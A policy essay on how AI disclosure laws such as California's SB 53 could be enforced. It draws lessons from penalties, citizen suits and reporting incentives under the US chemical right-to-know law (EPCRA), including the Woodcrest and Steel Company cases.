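# Enforcing AI disclosure duties through penalties, private suits and whistleblower channels

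## What disclosure duties are and how they can be enforced

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority. *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham's 2023 commentary for Harvard's Ash Center, traces such duties in American law from the financial reports that Congress required of public companies in the 1930s, through nutrition labels and car safety ratings, to the rules then under discussion for artificial intelligence. Several of those AI rules are now law. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, among other duties summarised by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. New York, Illinois and the European Union have similar laws.

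All of these laws rely on companies to report on themselves. This makes the rules cheap to administer, but it leaves most of the evidence with the party that has the most to hide. Whether a disclosure duty constrains a company therefore depends on who outside its management can discover that a claim is false, and on what they can do about it.

The United States has dealt with this problem in the chemical industry for four decades. In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate that killed more than 2,000 people. Nine months later, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, left more than 150 people needing medical attention, according to *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996). Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA). Facilities must report accidental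 releases immediately and file inventories of the hazardous chemicals they keep. They must also file a yearly form for each toxic chemical they make or use above a threshold, from a list of more than 600, according to *What is EPCRA?* by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA publishes the yearly forms as a database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

EPCRA is comparable to the AI laws because it only requires industry to provide information and sets no limit on what a plant may release. It also became a model for other disclosure rules. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, describes a wave of such rules that followed the apparent success of TRI, but concludes from later studies that the celebrated fall in toxic releases came largely from changes in paperwork. That casts serious doubt on disclosure as a way to cut pollution. Whether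 companies obey the duty to disclose is a separate question, on which EPCRA has a long record because both government lawyers and private groups can enforce it.

### Four ways to breach the duty

A company can breach a disclosure duty by filing nothing, by filing late, by leaving things out, or by filing something false.

Outsiders can often detect a missing or late report, because they need only a public file, a deadline and some reason to think the duty applies. In 1995 the non-profit Citizens for a Better Environment alleged that a Chicago steel company had never filed its EPCRA forms. The company's lawyer agreed that this was true when the judges asked about it at oral argument in *Citizens for a Better Environment v. the Steel Company* (Seventh Circuit, 1996).

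A missing incident report is harder to spot because incident reports have no fixed due date. An outsider who sees no report cannot tell whether there was no incident or the developer concealed one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so members of the public have no right under that act to check whether a given developer filed one. The exemption also covers developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

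Omissions are harder to detect because readers see only what the company chose to publish. Some omissions are also lawful. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, four AI transparency bills each let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their safety documents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an omission hides a legitimate secret or an embarrassing test result.

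False statements are easier to detect when they concern something measurable. Laboratories can test food, for example. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a random sample taken by the US Food and Drug Administration in 1994, in which 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Chemical releases can also be measured. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, early studies put actual releases at up to 2.5 times what companies had reported.

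Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked plants' reported air emissions in two ways that need no access to the plants. They compared the reports with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor readings. They also compared the first digits of the reported figures with Benford's law, which says that in many natural collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented or carelessly guessed numbers tend not to fit this pattern, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it.

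Neither check proves that a particular plant lied. A monitor picks up every source nearby. EPCRA also requires no measurements beyond those that other laws already require, so an inaccurate form may be a poor estimate made in good faith. Still, there is a true number of pounds released, and an outsider with the right instrument can estimate it roughly.

Many AI safety claims have no such number behind them. If a developer states that its safeguards reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, that is a judgment on which two honest experts could disagree. To show that the statement was false in a way that matters in court, someone would probably have to show that the company did not believe it or had no basis for it, and the evidence for either is in internal messages and test logs. Other AI claims are plain statements of fact, such as that a certain test took place before release,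 but the proof is usually inside the company too. Shen and colleagues make this point about training data. Nobody can find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. A worker or data vendor who knows the facts may have to prompt any check of such claims.

### Who can act on a breach

There are three channels for enforcing a disclosure duty, and a different person sets each in motion.

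A public authority starts the case when the remedy is a government penalty. This is usually a civil penalty, which is money the violator pays to the government without a criminal conviction. EPA can seek such penalties under EPCRA, and California's attorney general can under SB 53. An authority may also have powers that no outsider has, such as an investigative subpoena (an enforceable order to hand over documents or testimony) or an audit right (power to examine a company's records, systems or staff without its consent).

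Agencies often lack the capacity to enforce disclosure duties well. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analyses Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) forms for likely errors and contacts facilities about them, as its *TRI Data Quality* describes. But Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues (2017), who studied self-reported discharges from wastewater plants, note that US environmental regulators worry about fraud in self-reports and think it is unlikely to be detected. The record on food labels is worse. Shen and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, and that it stopped random sampling despite what the samples had shown.

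In a private suit, someone outside government sues over a violation. The law must give that person the right to sue, which lawyers call a private right of action. EPCRA gives this right to "any person", who must first give 60 days' notice, and any civil penalty goes to the US Treasury rather than to the person who sued. Lawyers call this a citizen suit. Many disclosure laws include no private right of action. Federal law doesn't let US consumers sue over a false nutrition label, for example, though it does let a competitor sue if it loses business to a deceptive claim.

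Even when a law lets people sue, a plaintiff in US federal court must also have standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. This requirement comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot simply waive it. The injury is obvious when a truck hits someone, but much less obvious when a company fails to publish a document, particularly one the plaintiff would never have read.

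State law can raise a similar barrier. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Shen and colleagues expect private enforcement to run through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires plaintiffs to have lost money because of the violation. An author whose books a company used to train a model without permission would have to show a loss caused by the company's failure to disclose that use. Losses from the copying itself would not count. A successful plaintiff could win only a court order or restitution, not a civil penalty.

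The whistleblower channel starts with an employee or contractor who knows that a filing is false. Whistleblowers usually cannot punish anyone themselves, but they can pass evidence to an authority, a journalist or a court. The law supports them mainly through anti-retaliation protection, which forbids employers to punish them for reporting. Bommasani and colleagues warn that many such rules cover only reports of illegal conduct, which may exclude dangerous but legal acts such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy.

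### When a breach pays

Economists have a simple way to ask whether all this enforcement is enough. As Becker (1974) assumes in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Take a company that cares only about money. Let *g* be what it gains from silence or a false report, *p* the probability that the breach ends in a penalty, and *f* the size of that penalty. If nothing happens the company keeps *g*, and if it has to pay it is left with *g* − *f*. On average the breach is worth

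(1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × (*g* − *f*) = *g* − *p* × *f*

so the company complies only when *p* × *f* is greater than *g*. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, has the plainest illustration: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters like a certain cost of $100.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer faces a $1 million penalty for any breach, and an honest safety report would cost it $200,000 in delayed sales.

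- If it files nothing, the gap is obvious and the chance of a penalty is 90%. The expected penalty is $900,000, far more than the $200,000 at stake, so it files.
- If it files a report with a false statement in it, the chance is 5%. The expected penalty is $50,000, and lying leaves it $150,000 better off on average.

Under the same law and the same $1 million penalty, the company files its report on time but lies in it. To deter the lie, the state would have to raise the chance of a penalty above 20% or the penalty above $4 million. If an honest report would cost the company $5 million in sales, a $1 million penalty would not deter the lie even if it were certain.

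Becker's *p* is the chance of conviction, so it depends on whether somebody notices the breach, whether somebody with the power to act brings a case, and whether the case succeeds. The three channels affect different parts of Becker's model. Legislators set the penalty, *f*, in the law, while subpoenas and audits help an authority notice and prove a breach. Citizen suits mostly raise the chance that somebody brings a case when the authority is busy or unwilling. Under EPCRA, they don't change the maximum penalty.

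Whistleblowers make it more likely that someone notices a false statement, and they may also supply the proof. Suppose that ten employees know about the false statement in the example, that each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, and that any report leads to a penalty. The chance of a penalty then rises from 5% to about 30%, which makes the lie unprofitable. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because colleagues share the same managers and stock options, and if one is afraid to speak, the others probably are too.

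The formula implies that a legislature could impose enormous fines instead of investigating, because halving *p* and doubling *f* makes no difference to an offender who is indifferent to risk. Stigler's objection is that punishment has to rise with the offence, since a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Disclosure laws have a similar problem. If a missing report and a false one carry the same maximum penalty, and the missing one is far easier to catch, a company with bad news has a reason to file a false report.

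The penalty for violating AB 2013 can be small compared with the legal risk of complying. Shen and colleagues put the civil penalty under the Unfair Competition Law at up to $2,500 per violation, while honestly disclosing the training data could expose a developer to copyright and privacy suits. They conclude that a developer may rationally decide not to comply.

The condition leaves out other reasons why companies comply or fail to. Some obey a disclosure law because it is the law, and others break it because they don't know about it. The Seventh Circuit noted that many industrial firms subject to EPCRA did not know it existed until long after it took effect. The larger omission is reputation, which can discourage or encourage honest disclosure. A 1995 study by the same James Hamilton, which *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reviews, found that share prices fell when companies disclosed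 their toxic releases, so an honest filing can hurt a company and add to the gain from silence. But being caught lying can hurt it more than any fine. Bommasani and colleagues recall that US tobacco companies suffered lasting damage to their reputation after litigation revealed what their own research showed about smoking.

Court orders also affect whether a breach is profitable, because a company that has to publish after all may lose what it gained by keeping quiet. In the earlier example, the developer had $5 million at stake and faced a $1 million penalty, so a breach was profitable however likely it was to be caught. If being caught also costs it the $5 million, the breach stops being profitable on average once the chance of being caught passes about 83%. This works only if the order arrives in time. If a court orders publication a year after the product has launched, the company may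 already have made most of its money.

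## Government penalties under the US chemical right-to-know law

EPCRA has four main reporting duties, which lawyers refer to by section number. The table lists each duty with the highest civil penalty EPA can currently seek for a first breach.

| Section | What the facility reports | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 | An accidental release of a listed chemical above a set quantity | State and local emergency officials | Immediately, with a written follow-up | $71,545 a day |
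| 311 | Safety data sheets for its hazardous chemicals, or a list of them | State emergency commission, local emergency committee, fire department | Within three months of first coming under the duty | $28,619 a day |
| 312 | An inventory of hazardous chemicals on site | The same three bodies | Every March 1 | $71,545 a day |
| 313 | Releases of each listed toxic chemical, for the TRI | EPA and the state | Every July 1 | $71,545 a day |

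Section 312 applies to facilities that must keep safety data sheets under workplace safety law. Section 313 is narrower. According to ELR (2011), a reference service on environmental law, it covers facilities in certain industries that have 10 or more employees and use a listed chemical above the threshold.

The public can read most of what companies file. Section 324 makes the inventories, release forms and follow-up accident notices available during normal working hours, and each local committee must advertise this once a year in the local newspapers. The Seventh Circuit explains that these committees include firefighters, community organisations and the media, as well as the industries that have to report.

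Under EPCRA, a company can ask officials not to reveal exactly where on its site it stores a chemical, and it can withhold information as a trade secret if it shows that the information qualifies. ELR notes that any person may petition EPA about a trade secret claim. If EPA finds the claim frivolous, the company owes a penalty of up to $71,545. The law also penalizes companies that fail to file.

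### The maximum penalties

In section 325 of EPCRA, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress originally set maximum penalties of $25,000 for most breaches and $10,000 for breaches of section 311. The current amounts date from January 2025 and are listed in *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Agencies normally raise them every year, but the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts, because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the October price index needed for the adjustment.

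EPA can impose most of these penalties by its own order or ask a court to impose them. A company has 30 days to appeal an EPA order to a federal district court. Section 325 sets harsher penalties for breaches involving accident notices than for those involving other reports, with the daily maximum tripling for a second breach to $214,637 at current rates.

Accident notices are also the only reports for which EPCRA itself sets prison terms. Anyone who "knowingly and willfully" fails to give notice of a release faces up to two years, or five for a repeat offence. EPCRA has no criminal penalty for lying on a TRI form, but a separate federal law makes it a crime to give the government false information. In its *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* (2017), EPA interprets that law as covering records that a company deliberately fills with misleading figures, and says prosecutors can also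 use it against a company that knowingly fails to file. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company knew, which is much harder than proving that a form was late.

For civil penalties, each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation, so the total can grow quickly. The Seventh Circuit also counts a separate violation for each body a company fails to inform. One missing inventory therefore produces three violations on its first day, worth up to $214,635 at current rates. A company that files a TRI form one year late could in theory owe EPA about $26 million for that one chemical.

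EPA asks for far less than this. The court described $25,000, then the maximum for one violation, as an amount EPA reserved for especially bad violators. The base penalty could be as low as $200.

### What a company actually pays

EPA's lawyers use a grid to work out the penalty for a section 313 breach. They first rate how much the breach harms the accuracy or availability of the public data, then consider the company's size and the amount of chemical involved. The top band is for companies with at least $10 million in sales and 50 employees whose facility used at least ten times the reporting threshold. The middle band is for companies that meet either the size test or the quantity test but not both, and the lowest is for those that meet neither. EPA has a separate penalty policy for the other three duties.

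These are the main entries in the grid that EPA published in 2017:

| Breach | Top band | Middle band | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a year or more late | $40,779 | $27,730 | $8,156 |
| Error that significantly compromises the data | $32,623 | $21,205 | $4,893 |
| Other data error | $24,467 | $16,312 | $2,447 |
| Form less than a year late (starting amount) | $16,312 | $9,787 | $1,631 |

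The amounts apply per chemical, per facility and per year. In EPA's example, which uses the original figure of $25,000, a large company fails to report two chemicals at each of three facilities and owes $150,000 (2 × 3 × $25,000).

If a form is less than a year late, the penalty climbs with each day of delay:

starting amount + (days late − 1) × (full amount − starting amount) / 365

where the full amount is the penalty for a form that is a year or more late. EPA works through the case of a large company that files one form on October 11, which is 102 days late. At the original rates the starting amount was $10,000 and the full amount $25,000, so the company owes $10,000 + 101 × $15,000 / 365, or $14,151. With the 2017 amounts the same delay costs $23,082. The legal maximum for those 102 days, at the rate then in force, was about $5.6 million.

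EPA then adjusts the result. One earlier EPCRA violation within five years adds 25%, and two add 50%. Cooperation with the inspectors can take off up to 15%, and a prompt good-faith effort to comply another 15%. EPA gives no reduction for ignorance of the law because it does not want to reward ignorance. It keeps true daily penalties mainly for companies that have already settled or lost cases over two earlier reporting periods, that still refuse to file after a case ends, or that broke the law knowingly.

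#### The Woodcrest case

*Woodcrest Mfg., Inc. v. USEPA* (US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, 1999) is an example involving a company that hadn't heard of the law. Woodcrest made children's toys in Peru, Indiana. In May 1992 an EPA inspector contacted the company, visited, and found that it used several chemicals above the reporting thresholds. It had never filed a report. Seven weeks after the first contact, Woodcrest sent EPA the forms for the three years it had missed, in a stack about three inches thick. It filed on time every year afterwards.

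Woodcrest then heard nothing for more than three years. In January 1996 EPA filed a complaint asking for $27,000 for the forms covering 1990. By then it was too late to seek penalties for 1988 and 1989.

The 1990 forms had been due in July 1991, so they were almost a year late. At $25,000 a day, the legal maximum was nearly $9 million for each chemical. EPA sought a tiny fraction of that, but Woodcrest thought even that was too much. An administrative judge at EPA ruled for the agency in 1997 without holding a hearing. On appeal, EPA's Environmental Appeals Board cut the penalty by 8%, to $24,840, because Woodcrest had cooperated with the inspector.

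Woodcrest went to federal court and lost in December 1999. The judge was annoyed with EPA, called its delay "baffling" and thought the case would probably cost the agency far more than it would collect. But the company had clearly missed the deadline, and a new hearing could not change that. EPA also didn't need to show standing, as a private group would.

The case took more than seven years from the first contact to the judgment, even though nobody disputed the breach. EPA seems unlikely to bring such cases often. But the facts were so simple that Woodcrest had almost no defence, which is the main advantage of a duty with a fixed deadline.

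#### Missing forms cost more than false ones

Filing costs an honest company little. The Seventh Circuit quotes EPA's 1990 estimate that a section 312 inventory takes about $326 a year in fixed costs, plus $44 to $147 in variable costs. If the penalty for not filing is $25,000, a company that skips the form just to save this money loses money on average once its chance of paying the penalty exceeds about 2%.

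The penalty grid has a serious flaw in how it treats companies with embarrassing chemical releases, which have more to gain from breaking the law. A large company pays $40,779 if it never files, but $24,467 if it files wrong numbers, or $32,623 if the error is significant. False numbers are also harder to catch, so a company that lies is less likely to be caught and pays a smaller penalty than one that never files.

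EPA has a reasonable motive for this, since most errors are probably honest and it would be harsh to treat a bad estimate like a refusal to report. The agency can also seek daily penalties or refer a case to criminal investigators if the company lied deliberately. But unless someone can prove the lie was deliberate, the company receives the penalty meant for careless mistakes.

EPA also requires settlements to cost the company at least what it gained from the breach. This would be enough to deter violations on its own only if EPA caught every violator.

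### Discounts for companies that report themselves

Since EPA can't check every form, it offers lower penalties to companies that admit they failed to file. The 1992 penalty policy for section 313 has two such reductions of 25%.

A company gets the first reduction if it sends EPA a signed statement and files the missing forms immediately or within 30 days. It can get a further reduction of up to 25% if it told EPA within 30 days of discovering the problem, had no recent violations, and took concrete steps to prevent another violation, such as hiring someone to handle compliance.

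To get the discount, a company must come forward before EPA announces an inspection or contacts it to find out whether it complies. Woodcrest filed only after the inspector had contacted it, so it would have been too late.

The reductions for data errors are larger. A big company that finds and reports its own error pays $3,262 if it does so by November 30 of the year the form was due, and $8,156 if it does so later. If EPA finds an ordinary error first, the company pays $24,467. EPA chose the November date because it needs to finish the public database, so the biggest reduction goes to corrections that arrive in time to be useful to readers.

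EPA doesn't normally offer the discount for breaches such as a failure to keep records, on the grounds that it would discover these "in almost all circumstances" anyway. That makes sense, as there is no point in rewarding disclosure of what an inspector will find without it.

EPA's general Audit Policy can reduce penalties further. In its penalty policy for a different chemical law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA explains that if a company meets the Audit Policy's conditions, it can have no "gravity-based" penalty, which is the part that reflects the seriousness of the breach. The Audit Policy replaced many of the older discounts under that law and may also have replaced the 25% reductions for TRI forms. EPA refers TRI companies to the Audit Policy on its enforcement page.

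The discount for confessing is a good deal for a company that forgot to file, but it probably does much less to bring in deliberate liars. A company that thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught would lose more on average by confessing, even with a 90% discount, and would also have to publish the true numbers. The discount works best on companies that already expect an inspection, or whose managers want to correct violations they inherited, for example by buying another company.

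### How EPA checks a report

If a company submits a form with blank answers, or with a chemical name that doesn't match its registry number, EPA can't enter the form properly into the database. It sends the company a notice and usually allows 30 days for corrections. But EPA enters a plausible but false number without sending a notice. It acknowledges this problem by defining a data quality error as generally one that staff would not readily detect while entering the data.

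To catch such errors, EPA needs the company's own records. Every facility must keep the documents behind each TRI form on site for three years. The penalties for missing records are well designed, because a company can't save money by throwing away the evidence of a bad estimate. A large company with no records pays $32,623, as much as for a significant error and more than for an ordinary one.

The records also matter because EPCRA requires only reasonable estimates, based on all readily available information. Even a report of zero releases is acceptable if zero is a reasonable estimate. A company can therefore publish a wrong number without breaking the law, so an inspector has to find out how the company arrived at it, including whether it ignored its own measurements or left out a waste stream. The same test applies when a company revises its figures. EPA will generally accept a revision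 based on new information or better methods, but the company should keep records showing that the information was new. If it had the information all along, it faces a penalty.

#### Power to enter the site

The source of EPA's authority to enter a plant and inspect these records is unclear. Section 325 lets the agency subpoena documents and testimony, but only in connection with penalty hearings, so the subpoenas help EPA prove a case it has already found.

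EPCRA gives its clearest right of entry to the local fire department. Under section 312, a facility that files an inventory must let the fire department inspect the site on request and must tell it where the chemicals are. According to EPA's *Inspections of facilities with chemicals present below TPQ*, the fire department can also ask to inspect a facility that has too little of a chemical to have to file.

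EPA's own rights of entry seem to come from laws other than EPCRA. A brochure by EPA (2022) sets out its inspection powers under seven statutes, including the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Superfund law on hazardous waste sites, and EPCRA is not among them. This omission is not conclusive, because the brochure covers federal facilities and government bodies are exempt from the penalties for breaching sections 311 to 313, so EPA may have had little reason to mention EPCRA.

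Still, the other powers are broad enough to be useful. Under the Clean Air Act, inspectors can copy records, examine monitoring equipment and take samples of emissions. Under the Superfund law, they can enter places where they reasonably believe there may be a release of a hazardous substance, if they need to enter to respond to the release or enforce the law. An inspector who visits a factory about its air permit may well find figures that contradict its TRI form. Companies also have a financial reason to let inspectors see their EPCRA records, because doing so counts towards the 15% discount for cooperation.

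EPA's *EPCRA Section 325* explains that state, tribal and local agencies, including local emergency committees, can also bring their own enforcement actions. This could help where EPA's regional office is busy, but a committee may have to take action against a company whose industry has a seat on it.

### How often EPA enforces the law, and what it misses

EPA's *TRI Compliance and Enforcement* says the agency has inspectors and lawyers for section 313 at headquarters and in all ten regional offices. The page lists six announcements of enforcement actions in 2024. In two of them, Clearwater Paper agreed to pay more than $367,000 over its reports of chlorine releases, and DeKalb Forge, an Illinois company, settled for $120,000. At least three of the six concerned inaccurate or improper reports, so EPA does sometimes pursue companies over the quality of what they file.

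The six announcements are a poor guide to the number of penalties because EPA doesn't issue a press release for every case. For the same reason, the lack of any 2025 entries on the page, which EPA last updated in July 2025, is weak evidence about enforcement that year. Court records are also a poor measure, because a company that pays what EPA asks never appears in a court decision. The Seventh Circuit counted only about 20 federal court decisions under EPCRA in the law's first ten years.

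The number of companies that should file and don't is harder to establish, because a company that has never filed isn't in the database EPA would search. Ignorance of the law was a large part of the problem in its early years. The Seventh Circuit's remark about this is based on a June 1991 review of the TRI by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Woodcrest had missed three years of forms by the time an inspector called. Such ignorance should fade as the law gets older, and EPA's refusal to accept it as an excuse gives companies a reason to find out whether they must file.

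Inaccurate reporting is a different problem, and it improves less with time. Checks like Marchi and Hamilton's give good reason to distrust the totals, but they would be weak evidence in a penalty case, because EPA has to show that a particular facility failed to make a reasonable estimate from the information it had. EPA could still use monitor readings to choose which plants to visit, and inspectors could then ask for the records.

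Inspectors can check a TRI form against other evidence because a factory buys chemicals, stores them, and turns them into products or waste, and each step leaves a trail. The Seventh Circuit noted that companies already have to compile most of the information for other purposes, which is why EPCRA costs them so little. To lie about its releases safely, a company would have to make the false figures agree with its purchase records, waste shipments and permits, and the fire department could still notice a tank that isn't in the inventory.

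## Citizen suits under the chemical right-to-know law

In 1997 EPA had about 20 people to enforce EPCRA nationwide, according to Dellinger, Schiffer and colleagues in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent*, which the Justice Department filed in the Supreme Court. Almost 22,000 facilities had filed toxic release forms for 1995. The General Accounting Office had estimated in 1991 that another 10,000, about one in three of those required to file, were not doing so. Roughly 860,000 facilities were subject to the inventory and data sheet duties. Section 326 lets people outside EPA bring some of the cases that its staff is too small to bring.

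### Who may sue, and for what

Under section 326 of the chemical right-to-know law, any person may sue the owner or operator of a facility for failing to file any of four documents: the written follow-up to an accident notice, the safety data sheets (or a list of them), the yearly inventory and the yearly toxic release form. The section does not allow suits over a failure to give the immediate accident notice. EPA's *Civil action attorney and court fees, awarding of fines* discusses a waste treatment plant that releases chlorine, tells nobody, and then refuses to send the written follow-up. A neighbour could sue over the missing follow-up but not over the failure to report the release immediately.

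Citizens can also sue government officials. According to EPA's *EPCRA Section 326*, they can sue EPA's Administrator for failing to publish the forms or maintain the public database, and a state governor for failing to give the public a way to see the information. They can also sue if EPA takes more than nine months to decide a petition against a trade secret claim, which gives outsiders some leverage over what companies withhold. State and local governments have separate grounds for suing companies. Those grounds don't cover toxic release forms, but EPCRA's definition of "person" includes states and towns, so they can presumably sue over those forms as citizens.

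The citizen must send the 60 days' notice to EPA, the state and the company. If EPA has started its own case by the end of the 60 days and is "diligently pursuing" it, the citizen can't sue. A case brought by the state doesn't block the citizen's suit. The United States and the state can both join a citizen's suit as of right.

The federal court can order the company to comply and can impose the same civil penalties that EPA could seek under section 325. It can also make the loser pay the winner's litigation costs, including lawyers and expert witnesses. This rule favours plaintiffs, because the Seventh Circuit held in 2000 that a winning company can recover its costs only if the suit was frivolous, groundless or in bad faith, or if the plaintiff continued it after it was clearly baseless. A citizen group may therefore recover its litigation costs, but it can't make a profit because the penalties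 go to the Treasury.

Settlements provide some of the benefit to the neighbours. Hecker (1997), in *Citizen Standing to Sue for Past EPCRA Violations*, describes one that required a door manufacturer to buy emergency equipment for local agencies and run a five-year programme to cut its use of toxic chemicals.

### The Steel Company's missing forms

The leading case on citizen suits under EPCRA concerns a Chicago steel firm, the Steel Company, that had never filed its forms. The chemicals it had failed to report included hydrochloric acid. Citizens for a Better Environment (CBE) had spent its own money finding out what the plant stored and released. It had also distributed a report on polluters in southeast Chicago that lacked the company's data.

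CBE sent its notice on March 16, 1995. On May 1 the company filed 15 overdue forms, going back to the first deadlines in 1988. EPA took no action, and CBE sued on August 7. By the complaint's calculations, the company could have owed more than $537 million, which at $25,000 a day per form equals an average delay of nearly four years. The company's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that the company was small and hadn't known about the law.

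The company argued that nothing was left to enforce because it had filed everything before CBE sued. Section 326 allows suits for "failure to" complete and submit a form "under" section 312 or 313, and two federal appeals courts read those words in opposite ways.

The Sixth Circuit had ruled first, in *Atlantic States Legal Foundation v. United Musical Instruments, U.S.A., Inc.* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995). An Ohio musical instrument maker had also filed its missing forms after getting a notice letter. The court reasoned that a late form is still a completed and submitted form, so the citizen had nothing to sue over. It noted that Congress gave EPA the broader power to penalize anyone who violates "any requirement" of section 313. It also thought the 60 days' notice would be pointless if a company couldn't avoid the suit by complying. The Supreme Court had read a similar notice rule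 in the Clean Water Act that way in its 1987 *Gwaltney* decision.

The Seventh Circuit disagreed in *Citizens for a Better Environment v. Steel Co* (1996). Judge Evans read "under" to mean "in accordance with the requirements of", and one of those requirements is the deadline. A failure can also be in the past. Notice would still let a company correct a mistaken accusation, stop the daily penalties from growing, or negotiate, and it would give EPA a chance to take over. Evans also worried that if filing late always ended the case, citizens could never recover the cost of finding violators, so they would mostly stop looking.

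The dispute over the word "under" affects whether citizens can sue over false reports. Dellinger and colleagues pointed out that if citizens can sue only when a company files no form at all, a company could lie on every line and still avoid a citizen suit. They thought "under" also allowed citizen suits over false and incomplete forms. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

### Why the Supreme Court dismissed the case

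The company hadn't challenged CBE's standing in the court of appeals, but it did in the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided the case on that ground in March 1998. Writing for the majority, Justice Scalia assumed, without deciding, that the lack of information had injured CBE. The suit failed because the Court thought none of the remedies CBE sought would redress that injury.

| What CBE asked for | Why the Court thought it wouldn't help CBE |
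|---|---|
| A declaration that the company had broken the law | Nobody disputed that it had |
| Penalties of $25,000 a day for each violation | The money would go to the Treasury |
| Its costs, including the cost of investigating the company | A plaintiff can't get standing by suing for the cost of suing, and section 326 covers only litigation costs |
| Permission to inspect the site and records periodically, at the company's expense | This could only prevent future violations, and CBE hadn't alleged that any were likely |
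| Copies of the compliance reports the company sent to EPA | The same |

The penalties caused the most disagreement. Dellinger and colleagues argued that the penalties would help the neighbours by making the company less likely to miss its next deadline. Injunctions work in much the same way, because a company that disobeys one also faces fines that go to the Treasury. The Court accepted that deterrence can count as a remedy, but only for a plaintiff who faces a continuing or threatened violation.

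The government argued that the Court should presume such a threat because the company had complied only after it was caught. Courts already make a similar presumption when a defendant changes its behaviour during a lawsuit. The majority refused to extend it, reasoning that the presumption can keep a properly begun case going but can't supply the injury a plaintiff needs to start one.

CBE's request to inspect the plant is the most relevant of its five requests to concerns about false reports. Granting it would have given a private group something close to an audit right for at least a year. The Court rejected it only because CBE had alleged only past violations. Justice O'Connor, joined by Justice Kennedy, wrote that the order might well have been a proper remedy if CBE had alleged a continuing or imminent violation.

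#### The separate opinions

All nine justices agreed that CBE should lose, but only six relied on standing. Justices Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg agreed with the Sixth Circuit that EPCRA doesn't let citizens sue over violations that are wholly in the past, and would have decided the case on that ground without reaching the constitutional question. Justice Breyer agreed with the majority that CBE lacked standing but didn't think courts must always decide standing first.

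Stevens also criticized the majority's reasoning about remedies, arguing that punishing a wrongdoer has long been one way to redress a private injury, even when the money goes to the government. The majority had conceded that the penalties might have counted as compensation if they had been payable to CBE. Stevens couldn't see why the separation of powers should depend on who receives the money, since a private citizen enforces the law either way.

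The majority reasoned that a plaintiff who gains nothing from a judgment except the satisfaction of seeing the law enforced has only the interest that every member of the public shares, and that protecting it is the executive's job. That worry is reasonable when plaintiffs have no connection to the violation, but it is less convincing here because CBE's members lived near the plant and the executive had told the Court that it supported the suit.

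After winning the case, the company asked for $270,000 in legal fees from CBE. The Seventh Circuit refused in 2000, finding the suit "misconceived" but not frivolous, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2001. The Washington Legal Foundation, which represented the company, said that the legal costs had contributed to the company's bankruptcy filing earlier that year.

### Does the ruling reward waiting?

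Critics thought the decision had more or less destroyed citizen suits under EPCRA. Roblan and Sage called it an "evisceration" in the subtitle of *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*. Mitchell (1999) stated the same conclusion in the title of *Environmental Law—A Citizen Suit Under EPCRA Is No Longer a Threat*.

Hecker, who had filed a brief supporting CBE, pointed out before the ruling that a company could ignore EPCRA until a notice letter arrived, file its forms within the 60 days, and then ignore EPCRA again until the next letter. In terms of Becker's model, the penalty a citizen can obtain falls to zero for any company that files in time, even if it has saved the cost of filing for years. The citizens still have to pay for their own investigations.

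Late forms are also less useful than punctual ones. A form filed in 1995 doesn't help firefighters who needed to know about a tank of acid in 1990. Dellinger and colleagues added that late forms are more likely to be inaccurate, because the company will probably have poorer data by then. Hecker reports that CBE also had evidence that the plant's releases rose during the years it didn't file and began to fall only after it started filing.

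The notice letter did, however, get the company to produce seven years of missing forms in 46 days, without a court order. If the main aim of EPCRA is to get information to the public, that is a decent outcome for the cost of an investigation and a letter.

The tactic may also be hard to repeat. If a company misses its deadlines, files after receiving notice and then misses them again, the next plaintiff has good reason to allege that it will keep doing so. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of oral argument in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1997), the company's own lawyer accepted that a citizen could in theory sue a likely repeat offender, even one that had filed within the 60 days.

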